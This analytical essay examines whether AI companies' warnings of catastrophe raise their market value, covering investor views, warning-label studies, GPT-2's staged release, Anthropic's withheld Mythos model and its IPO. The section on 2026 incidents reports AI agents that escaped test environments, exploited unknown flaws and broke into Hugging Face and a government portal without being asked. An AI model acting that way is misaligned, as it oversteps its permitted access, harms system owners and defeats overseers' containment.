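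However, attention is worth most to a company that few people have heard of. Anthropic had raised $65 billion four months earlier, so the large funds that would buy most of its shares would already have known of it. Warnings of extinction may not engage the public especially well, either. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme at mobilising them, in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential. The test was about moving people to act, though, and a story can attract many readers without doing that.

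Other people Peck interviewed were indifferent or uneasy. When she asked Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, whether investors care about an AI apocalypse, he answered "No" and said that the question doesn't usually come up in meetings. This indifference makes financial sense, because an investor who sold Anthropic's shares and bought government bonds would still die if the company's technology caused human extinction. The possibility of extinction is therefore no reason to prefer the bonds. A warning should affect the share price only through what it implies about futures in which shareholders are alive to collect the money.

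Some of those futures would be bad for investors. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said that opinions were "all over the map" and that some investors thought the talk of doom could backfire if the White House took a stake in the company. If the company issued new shares to the government, existing shareholders would own a smaller fraction of the business. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the financial firm Siebert, was far more worried about operational or security failures than about the end of humanity. He gave the example of CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after it released a faulty software update.

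These four people's opinions about how investors think aren't evidence of what anyone paid, and they don't support the simple explanation that warnings of extinction make investors buy. Sarma thinks investors ignore the warnings, Singh sees commercial advantages in them, and Kedrosky's colleagues in the market fear what a frightened government might do.

### An invented valuation

An invented example makes it easier to see how these considerations combine. Suppose investors see two possible futures for an AI company. In the ordinary one, it is a successful software business worth $300 billion. In the transformative one, its systems do much of the world's work and it is worth $5 trillion. If investors give the ordinary future a probability of 0.9 and the transformative one a probability of 0.1, they will value the company at

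0.9 × $300bn + 0.1 × $5,000bn = $770bn.

The chief executive then warns that the company's next models could be catastrophically dangerous. Investors infer that the models are better than they had thought and raise the probability of the transformative future to 0.15. The value becomes

0.85 × $300bn + 0.15 × $5,000bn = $1,005bn.

So far the warning has added $235 billion to the company's value. But the transformative future now accounts for $750 billion of that value, and the same warning might make investors expect to lose some of the $750 billion to regulation, lawsuits or state control. An expected loss of $235 billion, or about 31 per cent of the $750 billion, would cancel the gain, and a larger one would leave the company worth less than before the warning.

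The table gives some other combinations, all equally invented.

| How investors respond to the warning | Probability of the transformative future | Share of its payoff they expect to lose | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't hear it | 0.10 | 0% | $770bn |
| They infer much more capability | 0.15 | 0% | $1,005bn |
| They infer much more capability and heavy state control | 0.15 | 50% | $630bn |
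| They infer slightly more capability and modest new rules | 0.11 | 10% | $762bn |
| They infer only modest new rules | 0.10 | 10% | $720bn |

For investors who already know the product well, the main news in a warning is that the government may become involved, so they are probably closest to the bottom of the table. Investors new to the product might react in the opposite way. The sum also overstates the company's value after a warning, because it assumes that new rules would cost the company nothing in the ordinary future.

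A warning might also help by changing other parts of the calculation. If investors imagine a larger market, they might value the company at $6 trillion instead of $5 trillion in the transformative future, which would raise the original $770 billion to $870 billion. Defensive spending could make the company worth more even in the ordinary future. Attention doesn't directly change any of these numbers, although it may lead more people to do the calculation.

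Theory alone therefore can't determine whether a warning raises or lowers a company's value. Swoboda and colleagues argue that corporations would take a risk by deliberately directing the public towards future dangers, because officials and voters would probably become more worried and demand more regulation. They may be right, but someone who expects weak regulation would expect only a small loss from it, and could conclude that the warning raises the company's value overall. Only evidence about how people respond to warnings can show which effect is larger.

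### How people respond to warnings

Psychologists have studied how warnings affect demand for more ordinary products. *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit*, a 1996 paper by Brad Bushman and Angela Stack, tested two opposite predictions about warning labels on violent television. People might resent being told what to do and want the programme more (the forbidden-fruit theory), or they might believe the warning and want it less (the tainted-fruit theory).

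*Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents* (Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof, 2012) summarizes an experiment in which 360 American college students, half men and half women, read one-paragraph descriptions of twelve fictitious films. The experimenters printed the warnings in capital letters between asterisks so that nobody would miss them. The results supported the forbidden-fruit theory, since warnings drew more viewers to violent material than labels that only described the content, especially when the warning came from the US Surgeon General.

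Gosselt and colleagues doubted that warnings would make products more attractive outside a laboratory. In most of the earlier experiments, participants knew almost nothing about the product except that it carried a prominent warning. In one from 1992, college students saw only the titles of nine rock albums and a sentence saying that one was the only album declared legally obscene in Great Britain. They ranked that album higher. Gosselt and colleagues showed 657 Dutch schoolchildren real film and game covers with the small age and content symbols they normally carry. The symbols did not make the products more attractive. An earlier American experiment with real album covers had found that warning labels put children off.

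This suggests that warnings attract people mainly when they have little other information, which partly supports the idea that risk warnings impress newcomers more than experienced users. Someone deciding whether to buy shares in a frontier AI company can consider more than a title and a label, including the company's revenue and usually the product itself. Age may matter too. A review of the earlier experiments found that the attraction of labelled material increased until about age 22 and then declined, and most fund managers are older than that.

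People can also want something without buying it. Bushman (1998), in *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption*, offered another 360 students three kinds of cream cheese. A third saw a warning from the Surgeon General that fatty food increases the risk of heart disease, a third saw only the fat content, and a third saw no label. Bushman wrote that the warning made people want the full-fat cheese more, but his figures support this only weakly, because students who saw the warning wanted it no more than those who saw no label. When choosing a cheese to eat, students who had seen the warning were less likely to pick the full-fat one. By analogy, a risk warning might make people curious about an AI company without making them want to own it.

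An important weakness of the analogy is that refusing the shares, unlike refusing the cheese, does not reduce a person's exposure to the product's dangers. People therefore have less reason, at least as investors, to avoid a dangerous AI company than to avoid a dangerous food.

A third line of research supports the critique better. *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (Steinhart, Carmon and Trope, 2013) describes four studies in which people saw advertisements with or without warnings of side effects, and in some cases could buy the product, such as cigarettes or artificial sweeteners. At first the warnings made people less likely to buy, as Scientific American reported, but some time later people who had seen them were more likely to buy than those who hadn't. Steinhart and colleagues suggest that with distance in time people think less about the side effects and more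 about how trustworthy the message seemed. In the same way, a chief executive who warns of catastrophe could seem more honest when he talks about revenue months later. The studies were about consumer products, though, and investors may not respond to warnings as shoppers do.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether messages about AI risk change how capable people think AI is, or how much they would be willing to invest in it. In a related study, political scientists at the University of Zurich showed people in the US and UK headlines about either catastrophic AI risks or present ones. The study included three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, according to Neuroscience News. The researchers measured worry, because they wanted to know whether fear of future catastrophe distracts people from present harms.

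*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people at Harvard who attended a talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Afterwards the median attendee put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development at 70 per cent. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among self-described experts, 20 per cent lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. The attendees had chosen to come and the survey had no control group, so the results are weak evidence about the general public. They do fit the label experiments, in which the people who knew least responded most.

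An experiment to test how warnings affect investors would not be hard to design. Researchers could give professional investors the same accounts and product test results for an AI company, show half of them a warning from its chief executive, and ask everyone what they would pay for a share. Until somebody does this, claims about the effect rest on anecdotes, analogies and price movements that have many other causes.

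### Whether the alarm followed the money

Investment in AI and public alarm about it grew at the same time, and critics see the alarm as a cause of the investment. Swoboda and colleagues trace both to ChatGPT and suggest that the alarm grew in response to the investment, which sped up development and gave people more to worry about.

The timing gives this account some support. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, an influential book about the danger of AI that humans can't control. If such ideas were enough to attract investors, funding for generative AI could have surged well before ChatGPT, but it surged after people could use the product. A critic might answer that a philosopher's book is poor advertising, and that warnings started to attract investment only when companies attached them to something they could sell.

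The objection also doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Nobody can tell from the $25.2 billion total for generative AI whether funding would have been the same without any alarm, or whether ChatGPT accounted for, say, $20 billion and alarm for the rest. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The institute presumably wouldn't welcome evidence that its warnings had enriched the companies it wants to restrain. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, which anyone can do because the argument is simple.

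Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that warnings of danger have made AI companies more valuable. Marcus is a cognitive scientist who wants much more work on AI safety but has long doubted that large language models will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. He criticizes people outside the companies who sincerely wanted to slow AI down but kept announcing that AGI was nearly here. In his view, they scored an own goal by giving the companies "essentially free publicity", helping to make them very rich, and convincing the White House that the technology was critical to the nation's survival.

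Like LeCun's charge against Hinton and Bengio, this argument could hold even if every warning were sincere. But it needs evidence that investors and officials acted because of what the alarmed outsiders said, and he mostly offers a sequence of events. He suggests that hype explains "perhaps in part" why Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, was so aggressive in his dispute with Anthropic, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. Investors could have formed their own opinion from the companies' rapidly growing sales, and officials from using the models.

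His essay recognises that the claim most likely to attract money is that powerful AI is coming soon, which other versions of the critique tend to miss. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the invented company's $5 trillion would be worth about $3.8 trillion today if it arrived in three years, and about $290 billion if it arrived in 30. A warning that AI could be catastrophic in the distant future should therefore do little for a company's price, however frightening it is, while a cheerful forecast of AGI in three years could raise it a great deal. If Marcus is right about the effect, much of it may come from short timelines, which optimists and pessimists in the industry often share.

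### What airlines learned about the word "safe"

A company's value also depends on its customers, and some businesses have concluded that customers don't like to hear about danger at all. Gioino compares Anthropic to the airlines. She cites research by the historian Richard Popp, according to which airlines had unwritten rules by the 1930s against advertisements that showed mountains, night flying, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because any of these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am broke with this habit in the 1980s and advertised its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, said the disaster finally convinced the industry to stop using the word "safe".

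Gioino thinks Amodei is repeating a mistake that airlines once made. By presenting itself as the safe company, she argues, Anthropic implies that the industry is unsafe, and the public concludes that Anthropic is unsafe too. Anthropic ran a television advertisement that opened on a burning house and later showed rows of tombstones, while a voice asked whether people can trust AI. Altman said he first thought it was satire.

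The polls she cites do show that the public distrusts AI. In a Gallup survey, nearly half of American adults under 30 said that AI does more harm than good. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than three-quarters of Americans said they trust AI only rarely or sometimes. But neither result shows that warnings caused the distrust. Amodei denies that they did and blames the industry for not yet delivering enough of the benefits it promised. Each explanation either suits the person offering it or is hard to test, and people could also distrust AI because of their own experience with it. Gioino notes that use of AI keeps climbing despite this distrust, which suggests that safety talk isn't driving customers away.

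The comparison with Pan Am is also imperfect. Pan Am assured passengers that they were secure and then suffered a catastrophic attack, so its campaign may have failed because of the bomb rather than because passengers disliked the subject. Anthropic's warnings are closer to the opposite of an assurance. If one of its models caused a serious accident, the company could at least say that it had warned people, although customers might reasonably ask why it had gone ahead.

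Gioino acknowledges that Anthropic's emphasis on catastrophic risk appeals to engineers, investors and businesses that buy AI, who see it as a sign of diligence. A hospital or bank that could be sued over a bad product may prefer a supplier that speaks openly about risks. An AI company can therefore win a contract with a bank through the same warning that makes the bank's own customers more suspicious of AI. A company that sells mostly to businesses might gain overall, at least until those customers start to complain to the bank or vote for stricter rules.

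## Models described as too dangerous to release

A company that declares a model too dangerous to release gives up sales, at least temporarily, which may make its warning more believable. Withholding the model also makes people curious about it. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic faced the same accusation when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

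### GPT-2

GPT-2 could continue a piece of writing for several realistic paragraphs. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, it took the unusual step of withholding the code and training data because it feared misuse such as fake news stories, according to Synced (2019). OpenAI then published the model in stages, which gave it a chance to look for misuse before releasing a more capable version. It released a version with 124 million parameters, or weights, in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November. OpenAI said in August that it might change its plans if people used the 774-million version maliciously or if one of the four research organisations studying the models reported a worrying result.

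The research gave some cause for concern. In a Cornell University study, 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real New York Times articles, though a person had helped choose the GPT-2 text. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But when OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Cornell's readers had also found the full model's writing barely more credible than that of the version already public (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10), which made OpenAI more inclined to release it. By August the company had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so holding it back could delay misuse but probably not prevent it.

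Fears about fake news from GPT-2 were probably exaggerated. Anyone could download the full model after November 2019, yet The Straits Times reports no consequence except greater intrigue. Before that release, a lack of harm might have meant that withholding the model had worked. OpenAI thought that misuse would become more likely as such models became more reliable and coherent.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had adopted a staged release for a similar model of its own. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them. This argument would justify a staged release even if GPT-2 was harmless, since a rehearsal doesn't require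 real danger, but for the same reason it doesn't justify alarming the public about the model. OpenAI eventually gave GPT-2 away, so it earned nothing from selling it, though its announcement of the full release ended with a notice that it was hiring.

### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

Clark later co-founded Anthropic, which made a much more specific claim about Mythos. On 7 April 2026, it announced that the model had found thousands of serious flaws that attackers could use, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws. The company did not plan to make this version generally available, but it hoped to eventually offer equally capable models with better safeguards.

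Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public but gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software first. The 11 named partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software could also use the model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. Anthropic was therefore letting some of the world's largest buyers of software try Mythos before they had to pay for it.

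Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic had published neither a comparison with existing automated security tools nor false-positive rates, which show how often Mythos reported flaws that didn't exist. Without those rates, nobody could tell how many of the thousands of reported flaws were real. Khlaaf also said that the restricted release served Anthropic's "safety first" image but "simply obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their claims". Ajder, another expert quoted in the same article, which the AI Now Institute republished in part, thought the claims were substantial and saw no "security theatre".

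Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) conceded some of this in advance in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They wrote that their claims were hard to verify because more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unfixed, and publishing the details would help attackers. They had also extrapolated their total from a sample. Professional reviewers had examined 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of them, and the team assumed that the rest would be similar. The team did compare Mythos with an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.6, though Khlaaf had asked about other kinds of tool. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times.

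An error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Carlini and colleagues wrote that all 112 bugs Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox were real. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that 22 of the 112 were security-sensitive. On these figures, the model's error rate is zero if only false reports count as errors, but about 80% if reports of real bugs that aren't security flaws also count.

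Anthropic published a proper error rate for Mythos on 22 May, 45 days after the announcement, in an update to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Independent security firms, with a little help from Anthropic, assessed 1,752 flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical in open-source software, and found that 90.6 per cent were real but only 62.4 per cent deserved one of those two ratings. This is a good record for an automated tool, but well below what the 89 per cent agreement in April had led readers to expect. The April sample may have been unusually favourable, since Anthropic was sending its most severe findings to reviewers first. The update answered half of Khlaaf's objection, which was reasonable when she made it.

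### What outsiders found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. A newer version of Mythos finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. With so few attempts, two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed.

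These simulations were easier than real attacks. The model started with access to the network, faced no defenders, and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems, but that nobody could yet say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

Firefox's developers provided evidence from real software. They fixed 423 security bugs in April, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Mythos found 271 of the bugs fixed in a single Firefox release, of which Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. More than 100 people contributed code to the wider effort. Mozilla also published a sample of the bug reports earlier than it normally would, so that other engineers could judge them.

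The same account also gives reasons for caution. An attacker can't necessarily use a flaw with a high rating, because breaking into Firefox generally takes several flaws in combination. Mozilla's logs show that Mythos repeatedly tried one line of attack that an earlier change to the browser's design had blocked. Mozilla also attributes its results partly to better software for directing the models and filtering their reports, so Mythos doesn't account for the whole increase. The number of bugs found and the speed of finding them were new, but The Next Web quotes Mozilla as saying that it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

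Mythos found much less in curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. It reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but the maintainers accepted only one, which was of low severity. They had already fixed at least 200 bugs with the help of other AI tools, so there were fewer left to find. Even so, the result was weaker than the April announcement alone would have led readers to expect.

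The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries but thought there was "something fishy about the data", because developers had fixed almost none of the flaws and Anthropic would not release the details. By Anthropic's count, developers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them, or about 14 per cent. Anthropic said that most of the reports were recent and that overworked maintainers had asked it to slow down, which is plausible because many maintainers are volunteers. But a fix is the clearest sign that a maintainer accepts a report, so until the fixes arrived, outsiders had to rely mainly on reviewers Anthropic had engaged.

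### Whether smaller models could do the same

Mythos would be less special and less dangerous than Anthropic said if cheap models that anyone can download could find the same flaws. AISLE, which operates its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, tested this by giving small open-weight models the relevant code for flaws from Anthropic's announcement. All eight models, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, according to AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. AISLE still said that the kind of results Anthropic described were real.

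Finding a flaw is much easier when someone has already picked out the code that contains it. Semgrep, which also makes security software, gave several models the whole file instead, and none found the flaw. When it gave them only the relevant function, they came closer, but none succeeded reliably. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* attributes AISLE's success to prompts that described how the flaw worked. AISLE then built a simple system to search code without such help. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the system repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw using models as small as before, and found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. AISLE found far fewer than thousands of flaws, but its results suggest that the software around a model can matter as much as the model.

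Semgrep later published something close to the comparison Khlaaf had wanted. On one set of code, 80 per cent of the flaws Mythos reported were real, but it found only 13.9 per cent of the real flaws, according to Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*. Mythos would get those percentages if, for example, it reported 25 flaws, 20 of them real, in code with 144. An earlier Claude model was just as accurate and found 69 per cent more flaws, and an open-weight model beat Mythos on both measures for $4.29 a run. However, Semgrep judged Mythos's answers by a different method and ran it in a product set up to look for many kinds of flaw at once. Semgrep and AISLE benefit if customers conclude that a good system matters more than an expensive model, while Anthropic benefits if they conclude the opposite.

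### A true claim and a convenient decision

Together, the results support Anthropic's claim that Mythos was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, though probably by a smaller margin than the announcement implied. They don't show whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level in AISI's tests, finishing the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, as Mythos had in April. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public.

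Anthropic may have been too cautious, or OpenAI may have been reckless. The simulation also may not have measured the ability that worried Anthropic most. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that their main concern was that Mythos could turn flaws into complete attacks, and Mythos scored highest on two new academic benchmarks that measure this ability. Anthropic had supported the development of both, which is a reason to want further tests. In April Anthropic predicted that such capabilities would soon spread to other developers. GPT-5.5 confirmed at least part of that prediction within weeks, which also reduced the protection gained by keeping Mythos private.

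The decision was convenient for Anthropic, though that doesn't make it wrong. It gave large customers access to something their competitors couldn't buy, and it produced headlines that an ordinary product launch would not have. Anthropic later released Fable 5, the version with extra safeguards, and by October it was offering security professionals three levels of access to its most capable models. A company sincerely waiting for safeguards would probably have done this, but so would one trying to build demand for an expensive product.

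Khlaaf's complaint about independent validation is also separate from the decision not to sell to the public, because a company can refuse to sell a model and still let critics test it. Anthropic let AISI and Mozilla test its model, and their tests confirmed a good part of its claim. Researchers it did not choose, such as those at AISLE, had to work from published examples. Giving a few of them access would have created little danger.

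### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A swarm of them had escaped from a test by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. Other companies then searched their own records. Anthropic found that its agents had broken out of a supposedly isolated test environment, and Google and Meta also disclosed cases, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Reuters counted more than 15 incidents involving OpenAI in two months. Australia's prime minister told the United Nations that OpenAI's agents had broken into a government health data portal.

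These incidents are evidence against the view that the warnings about hacking were exaggerated. AISI's simulations had left open whether models could attack real systems, and at Hugging Face agents did attack one. Nobody had asked them to, so the incident also supports older warnings that AI systems might pursue a goal by means their makers never intended. The evidence is stronger for OpenAI's models than for Mythos, because the Hugging Face agents were OpenAI's. Its strength also varies between incidents. Exploiting unknown flaws takes great skill, but escaping a badly configured test environment may take very little. In another case, OpenAI's agents accessed public information on the websites of two US government agencies, which by itself is hardly an attack.

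The other reading is that the companies were using their own negligence as advertising. They had said publicly that their models could find ways into almost any software, and then ran such models in test environments that failed to contain them. Each disclosure repeated the claim that the products were astonishingly capable and made it more vivid. A company could even prefer that people hear about agents too clever to contain than about engineers who set up a test carelessly.

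Both readings can be correct. If the imagined explosives firm blew out windows across the street while testing its new product, the accident would show both that the chemist was right about its strength and that the firm ran a dangerous yard. OpenAI's incidents don't look like advertising, though. Outside researchers and a foreign head of government revealed some of them, which the company could not have planned, and OpenAI apologised to Australia, paused training of its most capable models and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The incidents therefore count against the claim that the companies invented the danger, but they don't show that every earlier warning was accurate. Breaking into a website is far less serious than human extinction, and nothing that happened in 2026 shows that GPT-2 was dangerous.

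### What makes a warning checkable

The warnings about Mythos were easier to test than those about GPT-2 because Anthropic named a particular ability that outsiders could try. Carlini and colleagues also partly solved the problem of secrecy by publishing hashes for some flaws. A hash is a short code computed from a document that doesn't reveal the document's contents. Once the document is published, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. They promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, so anything they reported on the day of the announcement was due by 20 August. The hashes can prove that Anthropic had a given report in April, but they can't show how many mistaken reports it left out.

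| Warning | Is the ability specific? | Has anyone published an error rate? | Can outsiders test it? | When could it fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 could help people spread fake news | Partly: convincing text, but no stated level of misuse | Not for misuse | Yes | OpenAI set no date |
| Mythos can find serious flaws in major software | Yes | Yes, after 45 days | Yes, if Anthropic admits them | Within 135 days of each report |
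| AI has a more than 10 per cent chance of killing humanity within a decade | No | No | Only the reasoning | 2036, and then only weakly |

The last row is the estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what their makers intend. Even with a deadline, the estimate is hard to test. If the true chance is 10 per cent, people will survive the decade nine times out of ten, so their survival would be only weak evidence for an estimate of 0.1 per cent over his. His estimate could still be reasonable, but the accuracy of the claims about Mythos supports it less than it might seem to, because a company can be right about what its model does today and badly wrong about the next ten years.

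Who chooses the outside tester also matters. According to Hindustan Times, Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government centre that tests advanced models, said the companies were drawing up their own auditing standards instead of asking for more oversight from the centre. A company that writes the standard can leave out the tests it expects to fail. For Mythos, AISI designed its own simulations and Mozilla decided which bugs were worth fixing, so their results are better evidence than anything in Anthropic's announcement.

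## What investors paid and what they were told

Investors paid less for each dollar of Anthropic's revenue between September 2025 and November 2026, even as warnings of catastrophe grew more alarming. If the warnings had made investors think better of the company, the price per dollar of revenue should have risen.

### Valuation against revenue

In September 2025 Anthropic raised $13 billion at a post-money valuation of $183 billion, a month after its run-rate revenue reached $5 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*. In February 2026 it raised another $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Including May's private round and November's public offering, investors bought shares from the company at four prices.

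| Date | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation divided by run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183bn | $5bn | 37 |
| February 2026 | $380bn | $14bn | 27 |
| May 2026 | $965bn | $47bn | 20.5 |
| November 2026, at the offer price of $83 | about $1,500bn | $81bn | 18.5 |

For November the table uses the fully diluted valuation because private investors usually count stock options and shares set aside for employees in post-money valuations, though the two measures don't match exactly. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026), a hostile commentary on a partisan site, lists about 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the offering, another 2.84 billion covered by employees' options and unvested awards, and 2.05 billion reserved for future grants. At $83 each, the reserved shares add $170 billion to the valuation. Excluding them lowers the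 ratio to about 16.4, and counting only the outstanding shares lowers it to about 13.5.

Comparing the price of a single share avoids this problem. Freedom Bunker puts May's price at $58.90, adjusted for a later share split. November's offer price was 41 per cent higher, and the first closing price, $97.17, was 65 per cent higher. Run-rate revenue had risen by 72 per cent, so even at the first closing price, investors paid slightly less for each dollar of revenue than investors had in May.

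The run rate for February is the least certain number in the table. The usual figure is $14 billion, but Anthropic was growing so fast that the choice of month matters a great deal. Henry Blodget, a well-known analyst during the dotcom boom, calculated that its revenue rose by 88 per cent in February alone, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). If Anthropic scaled up January's revenue to get $14 billion, the same method a month later would have given about $26 billion, and the ratio would have been about 14 instead of 27. The ratio's overall fall since September 2025 doesn't depend on that month.

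On the usual figures, Anthropic's revenue grew about 5.8-fold from February to November, and its valuation grew about 3.9-fold. If investors had still paid 27 times run-rate revenue in November, the company would have been worth about $2.2 trillion. Revenue growth is therefore more than enough to account for the rise in valuation.

That weakens the claim that fear inflated the price, but doesn't refute it. Warnings could have increased revenue by creating demand for AI as a defence, which would have raised the valuation without raising its ratio to revenue.

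The ratio might also have fallen further without the warnings. It usually falls as a fast-growing company's growth slows, because investors are paying for future revenue. For example, investors willing to pay 15 times next year's revenue will pay 45 times this year's if they expect revenue to triple, but only about 19 times if they expect it to grow by a quarter. On Blodget's figures, Anthropic's monthly growth fell from 88 per cent in February to 4 per cent in September, before its run rate jumped by $10 billion in October. The figures in the table are consistent with the ratio falling to 15 had Anthropic given no warnings, in which case the warnings had added about $280 billion to its valuation by November.

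### Why the estimate fell from $2 trillion

Investors had expected to pay more. In early October, prospective buyers thought a fair valuation might be as high as $2 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic IPO investors revisit valuation after selloff* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. They lowered their estimate to $1.4–1.5 trillion later that month, after Anthropic briefed them on its latest results, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion in early November. The reports don't state whether these figures were fully diluted.

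The Daily Upside's *Anthropic’s IPO Stares Down a Wobbly AI Trade* attributes the first cut to slowing revenue growth and fears of an AI bubble. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 per cent in the second quarter and 47 per cent in the third. After its first operating profit, of $974 million, the company made a loss of $567 million, which it blamed on expensive short-term computing. It had also committed to spending about $900 billion, mostly on computing power. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at Swissquote Bank, told Reuters that investors had shifted their attention from growth to the cost of sustaining it (CNA, *Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation in test of Wall Street's AI fervor*).

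The second cut followed a crash on 5 November, when the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies that includes most of the big technology firms, fell by 6.4 per cent and lost $2.3 trillion in value, a record for one day. Democrats had just won control of Congress, and investors expected them to scrutinise data-centre construction more closely. If the industry's warnings helped turn voters against it, they contributed to the crash and lowered Anthropic's price. But data centres had become an election issue in their own right, and nobody has measured how many votes fear of rogue AI changed.

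The timing of the warnings is mixed evidence that fear attracts investors. The $2 trillion estimate came only weeks after the most prominent warnings of the year, in September, but the warnings continued while the estimate fell. Anthropic published its prospectus, which included a passage about existential risk, on 26 October, between the peak and the low.

On 10 November the company offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It sold 980 million at $83, because investors ordered several times as many as it had offered. Investors who expect to receive only part of their order often ask for more shares than they want, so the orders may overstate their enthusiasm. Freedom Bunker notes that buyers ordered about 20 times the shares available when the chip-maker Cerebras listed, and that Cerebras now trades far below its offer price.

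Many of the buyers also had reasons to buy that were unrelated to opinions of AI. The research firm Intropic estimated that index funds, which buy whatever enters their index, would account for about 28 per cent of the shares on offer, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale at the offer price. All seven supply Anthropic with chips or cloud computing, so they were partly paying for future orders.

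The investors and analysts who explained the demand to reporters mostly talked about growth and scarcity. Brad Gerstner, whose fund Altimeter asked for $5 billion of shares, called the offering one of the best ways to invest in AI applications, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Lukas Muehlbauer of IPOX, which studies new listings, suggested that some buyers didn't want to miss a rare opportunity, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. The doubters in the same article worried about profits and about paying too much on the first day. None of them gave danger as a reason to buy or to stay away, although an investor could get the impression from safety warnings that a technology is powerful and later forget the source.

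### The Monday after Amodei's essay

Valuations months apart reflect everything that happened in between. Economists who want to isolate the effect of one announcement use an event study, which looks at a day or two around it. They first estimate how a share usually moves with the market, using several months of earlier prices. They then compare what the share did after the announcement with what the market's movement would have predicted:

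abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

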